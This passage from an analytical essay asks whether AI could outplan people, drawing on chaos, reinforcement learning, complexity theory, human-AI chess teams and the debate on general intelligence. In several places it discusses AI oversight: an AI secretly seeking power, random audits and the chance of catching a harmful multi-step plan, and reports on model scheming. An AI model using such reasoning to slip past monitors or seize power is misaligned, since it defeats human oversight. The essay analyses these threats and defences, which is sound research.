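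Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used data on the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to every starting state, the error fell by only 1–2%, so almost all of the gain came from adjustments specific to each date. Some of the gain probably came from offsetting GraphCast's flaws. In a second model, Pangu-Weather, the same adjusted starting states reduced the error at four days by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

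The atmosphere may therefore be predictable for about a month, twice as long as meteorologists thought, though nobody knows how to find the right starting conditions in time to use them. A supposed limit of nature can turn out to be partly a limit of existing methods. Even so, a month is much shorter than the decade a corporate strategy might cover.

Barak and Edelman extend the pattern from weather forecasting to companies and countries by analogy. They call their graph of the pattern a cartoon and don't claim that these systems meet the formal definition of chaos. They don't estimate how quickly errors in predicting a company's future would double, so the analogy can't show whether a better strategist's advantage would last six months or thirty years.

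It also fails for things that accumulate. Temperatures stay within a fixed range, so after a few months one warm afternoon makes no difference to a forecast. Money and technology don't return to an average this way. If two companies start at the same size and one grows 2% a year faster, it will be about 2.7 times as large after 50 years, even if its managers can't foresee events in year 50. Broad features can also be predictable when details aren't, as with the melting ice cube in the previous section.

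### What the Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman take their evidence about people from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of the cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. The table gives average scores in standard deviations above the mean.

| Occupation | Test score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
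| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman treat such scores as a rough measure of how quickly someone can process information, the ability they expect to be AI's main advantage. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on this ability, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. But chief executives of large companies score lower than doctors, although they earn three times as much.

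This inference works only if leadership depends on almost nothing besides what the test measures. Suppose boards choose the best one person in a thousand by overall fitness for the job, and fitness follows a normal distribution. The people chosen average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in fitness. If test scores have a correlation of 0.25 with fitness, their average test score is 0.25 × 3.4, or 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The Swedish figure is therefore compatible with each extra standard deviation on the test making a person a quarter of a standard deviation fitter for the job. That effect is modest, but nothing in the data suggests that it stops at the top of the range.

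Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85. Barak and Edelman count a decision as longer-horizon if it covers more time or more people, so by their definition the executives with the longest horizons have the highest scores. This may be because larger companies get their first choice of candidates, but then their boards must value either the ability the test measures or something that goes with it.

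A bigger difficulty is that the data cover only men with human reading speeds and memories. An AI that could read every invoice, email and customer record in a large company would differ from the company's chief executive far more than any two of these men differ from each other. The scores are weak evidence that, among people, this kind of ability matters less for leadership than for medicine, but they can't show what a much larger amount of it would do.

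### Training a system for long tasks

Barak and Edelman also argue that developers will have trouble training AI to pursue long-term goals well. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding actions that turn out well. Suppose the reward comes only after *H* steps, and at every step there is a probability *p* of a mistake that makes success impossible. The share of attempts that reach the reward is

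$$(1-p)^H$$

If each step carries a 1% chance of a dead end, about 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only 0.004%, or about one in 23,000, survive 1,000. The system would therefore have far fewer successes to learn from on the longer task. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, avoided much of this problem because the rules allow few moves and the program could go back to an earlier position and try something else, which is impossible when running a real company.

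The formula also shows how developers could get round the problem. If the system makes a tenth as many fatal mistakes, so that *p* is 0.1%, about 37% of attempts survive 1,000 steps. Mistakes that the system can notice and repair aren't fatal, so they don't count towards *p*. Developers could also divide the 1,000 steps into ten stages of 100, reward the system after each stage, and let it restart from the last stage it completed. At the original 1% risk, each stage would take 2.7 attempts on average, so the whole task would take about 27 attempts at 100 steps instead of 23,000 attempts at the full 1,000.

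Reinforcement learning has had much more success outside games and other simple settings since 2022, when Barak and Edelman described that success as very limited. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, developers now train models extensively by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, and any such task can become training material. Before this training, the models learn to predict enormous amounts of text, including many accounts of how lengthy projects succeed or fail, so they make fewer fatal mistakes from the beginning than they would if they started with random actions.

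This progress fits part of the 2022 argument, because developers have made it on work that is easy to grade. METR warns that, for the same reason, it is hard to design an automatically graded test that doesn't overestimate a model's performance in the real world. Learning from long tasks is also still inefficient, because a pass or fail mark carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took a minute or a month. Intermediate rewards carry more, but someone has to know which steps count as progress. No check comparable to running code against its tests can show in the first month whether a ten-year strategy is working.

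Barak's later essays assume rapid progress, and one of them weakens the distinction between short-term and long-term AI. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), he assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every six months, and suggests that task length may eventually stop mattering. People divide long projects into pieces that take a day, a week or a quarter. Barak believes that even Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, broke the work into intermediate results. An AI that could do every piece might be able to do whatever any group of people could do over any length of time. If so, a company or an AI could build long-term competence by combining short-term skills. Barak also notes that AI may have to learn from experiments and actions in the real world, which could slow progress, but he saw no sign of such a slowdown.

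In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak describes capabilities as still improving exponentially and doesn't return to his 2022 argument. He reports that models show little scheming or collusion, so people can use them to monitor other models, a job the 2022 essay proposed for short-term AI. In *Six thoughts on AI safety* (2025), he continued to hold that humanity could survive a superintelligence whose goals conflict with our own. He seems to have become more impressed by what AI can do while still believing that people could hold their own against it.

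### Whether hard problems hold AI back

Limits on computing would restrict a planner even in a perfectly predictable world. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If a planner has to search every combination of settings for a set of interacting two-position levers, each extra lever doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more levers in the same time. For such a search, the return to computing power is logarithmic, like the return to more precise measurement.

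Critics of the intelligence explosion have used this kind of reasoning. The writer Ramez Naam, for example, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern discusses this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and points out that the AI could do better by copying itself.

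A consistent version of the calculation gives a less drastic result. Suppose a team with intelligence 1 can build an AI with intelligence 2 in a year, and that an AI with twice the intelligence does twice as much design work. The AI can build a successor with intelligence 2√2, or about 2.8. The next two reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and the series levels off at 4, four times the level of the original team. Gwern argues that what matters is how far above humanity the improvement ends, and that an AI could raise that limit by using more computers or more time.

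Barak and Edelman make a similar point about neural networks, whose performance follows scaling laws, regular curves that relate it to the data and computing power used in training. If these curves reflect hard limits, an AI couldn't keep improving just by rewriting its own code. But the curves are based on methods that researchers have already tried, so they can't show how much a new method would improve performance.

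Gwern reconstructs the general argument from complexity and rejects or doubts every step. According to the argument, most important tasks are so hard that agents can solve only small cases of them. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, so it gains only slightly larger rewards, and these make little difference in the long run.

The difficulty usually lies in solving the worst possible cases exactly. Finding the shortest route through a set of stops, which is close to ORION's task, is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Go belongs to a class of problems that may be harder still, but programs play it far better than people do without needing to play perfectly.

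Some problems are hard even in typical cases, and modern encryption relies on them. Gwern uses documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency to show that this difficulty can matter little. The agency read protected messages without solving the mathematical problems behind the encryption, by intercepting computers in the post, tapping fibre-optic cables and stealing keys. A hard problem protects people only when there is no easier way to the same goal, and a large set of possible actions makes an easier way more likely.

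Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 rating of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. Under the rating formula, Komodo would be expected to score 94% of the points against Carlsen. If that were also its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. That seems right, but it answers only the argument about computing. In the route problem, the map shows every city and the cities don't move. But a faster computer can't predict a storm from measurements that nobody took, or know what a rival will do before the rival has decided. No amount of computing power removes this irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that no forecaster could predict from the information available.

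### Steering without a long forecast

A planner with a goal ten years away doesn't necessarily need a ten-year forecast. Gwern quotes a saying usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that people will predict the stable processes and that the unstable ones "we shall control". For example, someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will lean in a minute, but they can keep it upright for that minute by watching it and moving their hand.

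Suppose any deviation from upright doubles at each step. The balancer measures the deviation and moves to cancel it. If *x*<sub>t</sub> is the true deviation at step *t*, *m*<sub>t</sub> the measured one and *w*<sub>t</sub> a new disturbance, then

$$x_{t+1} = 2\,(x_t - m_t) + w_t$$

If the measurement is accurate to within 1 millimetre and each new disturbance is at most 1 millimetre, the balancer can keep the deviation after each correction to at most 3 millimetres by looking no more than one step ahead. Without corrections, an initial deviation of 1 millimetre would grow to more than a metre in ten steps.

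Delay is much more damaging. If each measurement arrives ten steps late, errors grow in the meantime, and the balancer can guarantee only that the deviation stays within about 4 metres. The result depends on how quickly the planner can observe and respond compared with how quickly errors grow. A fast AI could therefore gain a large advantage over a slow organisation in an unpredictable world, even if it could forecast no further ahead.

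A planner can also do better without better forecasts by keeping its options open. Suppose a company has to build a factory before it knows which of two products customers will want, and each is equally likely. A factory that can make only one of them earns 10 million dollars if the guess is right and loses 10 million if it is wrong, so on average it earns nothing. A flexible factory costs 2 million more but can make either product, so it earns 8 million in both cases. Money, computing power and allies are useful in the same way, because they help in many possible futures.

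A third possibility is to make the world easier to predict. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots that navigate worse than people until someone puts lines or barcodes on the floor. The warehouse program in the previous section would have a similar reason to control its suppliers.

These methods work only if the planner notices errors in time, can correct them, and survives the ones it makes. Meteorologists can track a hurricane hour by hour, but nobody can steer it. The American planners in Vietnam could act on a huge scale but couldn't measure whether they were succeeding. Opponents make feedback harder to use because they hide information and respond to every correction. An AI secretly trying to take power could learn little without testing parts of its plan, and a failed test might alert the people it was trying to deceive.

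Barak and Edelman have good reason to doubt plans that depend on a long chain of predictions. If a plan needs 20 independent predictions to come true and each has a 90% chance, the plan has only a 12% chance of succeeding. But a capable planner would have little reason to rely on such a plan when it could adjust after each step. Their argument is much stronger against elaborate fixed plans than against the ability to achieve long-term goals in general.

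They could reply that people with AI advisers can also move forward in measurable steps and correct their course. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise expect people with good tools to remain in control. Unpredictability alone doesn't favour either side, because it would limit the forecasts of human and AI chief executives alike. The all-AI company would still gain an advantage if its rival lost too much time waiting for a person to approve each correction.

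## The case that humans with tools keep pace

An AI that ran a company would gain much less if its human rivals could use AI to do the same things. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that those rivals could. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, while remaining a tool that people control. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but like Barak and Edelman, they compare AI with people who also have AI, and they don't think those people would fall far behind.

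### Tools and power

Narayanan and Kapoor consider "intelligence" too vague for comparing people with machines. They divide it into capability, roughly what a system can do, and power, "the ability to modify one's environment". A very capable system has little power without money, machinery or access to other computers. They describe the feared catastrophe as a chain in which growing capability gives AI growing power, until it has enough to escape human control. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they try to give it harmless goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead restrict AI's power while letting its capability grow.

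Those who argue that humans with tools can keep pace with AI cite history. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but accumulated knowledge and technology let them change the planet's climate. So the brains that Bostrom credits for humanity's dominance can't explain this growth in power.

*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) argues that AI won't surpass people by as much as people surpass chimpanzees. Unlike chimpanzees, humans have symbolic language and build on their ancestors' inventions. Vinding thinks a species can go from lacking these abilities to having them only once. An AI could make physics more accurate, for example, but people already have physics and can use it to work out some limits on what any machine could do.

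Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Cleverer engineers could improve them, but Vinding puts the efficiency of most machines at 15–40% of the physical maximum, so their efficiency could double fewer than three times. Brainpower is therefore only one part of intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it, which is the ability to achieve goals. An AI could far exceed people in brainpower without exceeding them by as much in that ability.

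Vinding is right to separate the two, but an AI can use the same tools as humans. It can read the same papers, run the same software and order from the same suppliers. The blogger oliviahelens makes this point in *AI is Not Normal Technology* and asks where technology came from, if not from intelligence. Limits on efficiency also leave room for better decisions. For example, the routing software ORION reduced UPS's mileage without making any van more efficient.

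### How much room there is above trained people

People with tools could keep pace with an AI if they were already close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor think they already are in most real-world thinking. They think chess programs beat people mainly because people calculate slowly, and that speed rarely matters so much elsewhere. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast part and keep control of the rest. In many other fields, they expect most of the remaining error to be impossible to remove.

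"AI as Normal Technology" makes two testable predictions. The first is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". The second is that the same will be true of persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Most laboratory tests of persuasion don't meet the condition about self-interest. In one study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. The word "meaningfully" is imprecise, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting (giving probabilities that don't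 match how often events happen). A later section covers the tests of both predictions.

Scott Alexander replies in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that a concept can be useful even if some cases are unclear. For example, it's unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. He agrees that some error can't be eliminated but sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. There isn't a single human level, because the best person in a city of a million usually beats the best in a village of a hundred.

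Human records also keep improving. Alexander points out that someone looking for the limit of forecasting in 1980 would have chosen professional pundits. By 2010 they would have chosen individual "superforecasters", the unusually accurate amateurs Tetlock identified, and by 2020 teams of them. This history makes it unlikely that today's best teams are exactly at the limit, though Alexander accepts that they may be near it.

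Vinding uses chess ratings to argue that the range of human skill is wide compared with the gap between the best human and the best possible play. A beginner is rated about 300 and Carlsen peaked at 2882. Vinding cites estimates of about 3600 for the best possible play, only about 700 points above Carlsen's peak. But a player rated 700 points below an opponent scores less than 2% of the available points in their games. A gap that size is more than enough to decide a contest, as was the smaller gap between Carlsen and the chess engine Komodo.

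oliviahelens doubts that slowness is the main human weakness. Prediction of protein structures stalled at about 40% accuracy until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and AI has proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for years. The protein example is weaker than it looks, because the earlier methods were largely computer programs too. The theorems are better evidence, since mathematicians had plenty of time.

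In a September 2025 guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis as a "very weak claim" about how technology and society affect each other, and said its core was not any specific impact. On that reading, the thesis could hold even if both predictions failed. Their confidence that people can control AI would then be harder to defend, because it rests partly on AI not becoming much more capable than the people who use it.

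### From using AI to matching it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use it. oliviahelens objects that this is true almost by definition, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people with AI. A person who accepts everything an AI suggests matches it but contributes nothing. To contribute something and still keep pace, people have to know when to overrule the AI.

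Suppose an AI answers a share *a* of questions correctly and a person reviews every answer. The person corrects a share *r* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. The share they get right together is

$$a + r(1-a) - s\,a$$

The person improves on the AI only if

$$\frac{r}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If the AI is right 70% of the time, a person must be at least 2.3 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one to avoid lowering accuracy. If the AI is right 98% of the time, they must be at least 49 times as likely. The table shows results for a person who corrects half of the AI's errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

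| AI alone | Person with AI | Effect of adding the person |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.5% | +11.5 points |
| 90% | 90.5% | +0.5 points |
| 96% | 93.2% | −2.8 points |
| 98% | 94.1% | −3.9 points |

The person's results improve as the AI improves, so a comparison with unaided work alone will show steady gains. But once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time, the person using it does worse than the AI would alone. The person could avoid this by overruling the AI less often as it improves, but its remaining errors may also become harder to spot.

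Researchers say a human-AI team shows "augmentation" when it does better than the person alone, and "synergy" when it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, uses this distinction to separate helping a player from outperforming the engine working alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't strictly require synergy, but it does require that people with AI tools not fall far behind the AI working alone.

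### Human–computer chess teams

Chess players have tried for decades to get a person and a program to play better together than either does alone. In "freestyle" tournaments, people can use any chess programs they like, and a person playing with programs is called a centaur. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398, used three computers to beat teams of strong grandmasters. Skill at using the programs evidently mattered more than skill at chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein's *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) notes that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight freestyle tournaments of 2005–2008, although programs could already beat the best humans.

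Freestyle teams and programs playing alone were closer in the quality of their moves than in the prizes they won. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge games from those years. Freestyle teams made up half the pool but produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But their average error was slightly larger than that of programs playing alone.

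By 2014 the centaurs' lead was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports results from a tournament that Nickel directed, after 18 of its 29 rounds. In 96 games against programs playing alone, centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13. They had played White more often, which is an advantage, and would have scored about 54% with equal numbers of games as White and Black. If the two sides were equally strong, a gap in wins at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Against a private program on unusually powerful hardware, centaurs broke even, with four wins each and 22 draws.

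According to Nickel, people helped by choosing better long-term strategies, comparing programs that disagreed and preparing openings against particular opponents. But they took longer and made mistakes in operating the software, while a program playing alone could keep calculating during its opponent's turn. In one game a centaur missed a win because several programs rated the winning move as no better than a draw. Stockfish found the win in about three minutes when left running on that position.

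oliviahelens says that the human became useless around 2013, which looks slightly early given these results, but others agree about the direction. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human's main job had been to choose between programs when they disagreed, and a program now does that as well. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that a human in a chess team can hardly do better than defer to the AI.

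Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated this decline. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which had learned only by playing itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The table gives the share of points that each player or team scored against a common opponent when Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Player or team | Share of points |
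|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Both, with a strong chess program as manager | 48–50% |
| Both, with a manager trained on the pair's results | 54% |
| Both, with a manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 80% |

When Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with stronger versions, the gains shrank. With the two strongest versions, neither of the realistic managers did better than Leela alone. The manager that could simulate the rest of the game still did, but it had complete knowledge of how the opponent would reply, which no real player has. Its results show that Maia's moves were still sometimes better than Leela's, but the realistic managers could not identify those moves well enough to benefit from them.

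The simulation also suggests that speed may not fully explain what happened in chess. Neither Maia nor Leela searched ahead. Leela became stronger by judging positions better, and its partner still stopped being useful.

### Experiments outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

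One set of experiments in that analysis used an AI that was 73% accurate on two tasks. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI's help, which means they corrected at least 63% of its errors. They detected fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI's help, four points worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

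These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, and found much the same result in 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, or 0.20 worse when eight outlying experiments were excluded. Picking the better performer after seeing the results makes this comparison slightly too strict, because luck sometimes decides which one is ahead. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants, so these averages may understate what trained professionals can do with AI.

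People who supervise an AI can trust it too much or too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A third study found that people tend to discount an AI's advice when it is right.

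Results from medicine are mixed. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* cites a randomised trial in which access to a language model didn't improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model alone did better than the doctors. It also cites a study in which a language model did help doctors.

Dividing the work between people and AI may succeed where having people review every answer fails. In over 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, the AI advised and a person decided. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to establish a gain. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better than the others, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may also have differed in other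 ways. Dividing the work also helps people only while they do some parts better than the AI.

### When the person slows the system down

Even a person who never makes a mistake takes time to check an AI's work. Suppose an AI needs 10 minutes for each step of a project and a person needs 2 minutes to approve it. Approval makes the project 20% longer. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, each step takes 6 seconds plus the same 2 minutes for approval, so the supervised project takes 21 times as long as an unsupervised one. If the person checked only one step in ten, it would take three times as long.

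Narayanan and Kapoor write that if a person has to approve every action an AI takes, usually either the person starts approving actions without really checking them, or a less safe competitor without such checks wins. They recommend audits, automatic monitoring, limits on access, and systems that call for a person only when something looks wrong. They expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work, and they think market forces will encourage this because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors.

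Occasional checks can work well against a plan with many steps. If a harmful plan needs 20 suspicious actions and a person checks a random tenth of all actions, the chance of checking at least one of them is 88%. But if the checker recognises only one suspicious action in five, the chance of catching the plan falls to 33%. For this reason, Alexander expects such controls to work while AI is close to human level, but not against a system much more capable than the people and tools checking it.

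The case for light supervision is strongest where a regulator can make every competitor accept the same delays. Narayanan and Kapoor cite aviation, where regulators held AI to existing safety standards. They leave out military AI, where an army that waits for human approval can't count on its enemy to wait too.

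## Whether one system can exceed humans in every field

Dividing work between people and AI helps only as long as people do some of it better. Whether they always will depends partly on the disputed question of whether any system can have truly general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across many different kinds of task. If none can, AIs might surpass people in many separate fields without any one AI surpassing them in all.

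### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that the term just means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. For example, people are terrible at chess because good play requires exploring an enormous tree of moves, and brains are too slow and have too little memory to do that. Computers mastered calculus decades ago, yet robots still can't do what any cat can. This is known as Moravec's paradox, in which tasks that people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to predict the consequences of actions and to use those predictions to plan.

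Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every possible environment. Hassabis concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, is general in this sense, and Hassabis considers brains and today's large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. He is not surprised that Magnus Carlsen, with limited memory and time, plays imperfect chess, but he is impressed that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

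The theoretical part of this reply proves little. An old laptop with unlimited storage is general in the same sense, because it could try every possible program until one worked. That could take longer than the 40 trillion years needed to test every setting of 100 interacting levers. Hassabis's examples from history are better evidence, because they show what people learned with real brains in a limited time.

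LeCun and three colleagues answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people can handle only a tiny sliver of all possible problems, and feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. The sliver is certainly tiny. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, and a function can answer yes or no for each, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> such functions, or about 10<sup>308</sup>. But almost all of them are patternless. Fewer than one in a thousand has a description even 1% shorter than a complete list of its answers. Nobody can learn a patternless function except by memorising it, so being unable to learn most functions is a very mild limitation.

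LeCun and Hassabis agree on most of the facts, including that machines play better chess than people and that brains evolved for other purposes. They disagree about whether "general" describes human intelligence. LeCun's view that it is specialized gives more reason to think an AI could outthink people, because a species that is good at only a narrow range of tasks should be easier to surpass.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

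Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to stop aiming for artificial general intelligence. They sort existing definitions by whether a system must already do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks people can do, or the important tasks people can do. They reject definitions that cover every computable task because no system with finite resources could meet them. They consider definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because those abilities aren't general. They also argue that nobody could test whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work, since the list of tasks keeps growing.

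Their replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

This definition rules out generality, but not the possibility that AI surpasses people. It is more ambitious than the usual definitions of AGI in that they require a system only to match humans. It is less demanding than superintelligence because the system needs to be able to learn each field, but doesn't need to have mastered all of them at once.

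That difference would matter very little if the system could learn a field in a week, but a great deal if it took ten years. Anyone who could copy the system could have a hundred copies each learn a different field at the same time. Together, the copies would exceed people in all hundred fields, much like Bostrom's collective superintelligence, even though each copy was a specialist.

### Kelly's many dimensions and Russell's reply

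The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is much worse than people at other kinds of thinking. Kelly expected AI to follow the engineer's rule that improving one property means giving up some of another. He compared minds with machines for physical work. Machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

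Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that a machine could exceed people on all the relevant dimensions, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. His second reply, which doesn't assume such a machine, is that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would therefore be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it.

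Kelly is right that a lead on every dimension would be a strange coincidence if abilities were distributed at random. If two minds were equally likely to lead on each of ten independent abilities, a given one would lead on all ten about once in a thousand cases. But developers look for a model's weaknesses and train it to fix them, and some abilities, such as writing software, help with many others.

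Russell's chimpanzee example shows that one mind can dominate another while being worse at something, but not which abilities an AI could lack and still dominate humans. Kelly's comparison with machinery also suggests a way around his own conclusion. No single machine beats a person at everything, but a factory owner can use all of them. An AI that could operate other AIs and machines would have the same advantage without being good at everything itself.

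### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialists using the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, any two search methods that never repeat a test perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

A case with three inputs is small enough to check by hand. Let A, B and C be three heights for a flood wall, from lowest to highest, and let the output be 1 if a wall of that height would hold and 0 if it wouldn't. There are eight possible functions. One engineer tests the heights from the lowest up and another from the highest down, and each stops at the first wall that holds.

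| Outputs at A, B, C | Tests needed, starting at A | Tests needed, starting at C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no wall holds | no wall holds |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each engineer succeeds on the first test for four of the eight functions, on the second for two and on the third for one. Testing the heights in any other order would give the same totals, because across all eight functions the result at one height doesn't help predict the results at the others.

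But half of these functions are absurd, because a low wall holds while a higher one fails. If higher walls are never weaker, only four remain: (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). In the three where a wall holds, the engineer who starts at the top needs one test, while the other needs two on average. The advantage of knowing this structure grows quickly with the number of heights. With 100 heights there are 2<sup>100</sup> functions, but higher walls are never weaker in only 101 of them. An engineer who knows this can find the lowest safe wall in at most seven tests by repeatedly halving the range.

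The theorem therefore has little bearing on the real world, where higher walls tend to be stronger and similar causes tend to have similar effects. Averaged over all possible functions, a human scientist would do no better than random guessing, and neither would a specialised program such as AlphaFold, so the theorem can't be an objection to general systems in particular. It does show that every learner needs some assumptions about the world. A general system can do well in many fields if the same assumptions hold in all of them.

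Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument from limited resources. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost nothing for each, while a specialist can put everything into one. But the number of fields that matter to people is finite, and much of what a system has to learn is common to many of them. Suppose each of *n* fields needs *c* units of training that all the fields share, such as reading and arithmetic, and *d* units of its own. Training *n* separate specialists costs *n*(*c* + *d*), while training one general system costs

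$$c + nd$$

If each of 100 fields requires 90 units that all the fields share and 10 of its own, the specialists need 10,000 units in total and the general system needs 1,090. If the fields had nothing in common, both would need the same number. If learning one field made the system worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer, the general system could need more. Many large models reduce this problem by sending each input to a specialised part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a general system might match a specialist this way, but they count it as specialisation.

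A general system doesn't have to match the best specialised AI to surpass people. Vinding estimates that the best possible chess would earn a rating of about 3600. A general system rated 400 points lower would still be about 300 points above Carlsen's peak.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Legg and Hutter's formal measure shows what complete generality would involve. They scored an agent π by how well it does in every environment that a computer program could simulate:

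$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

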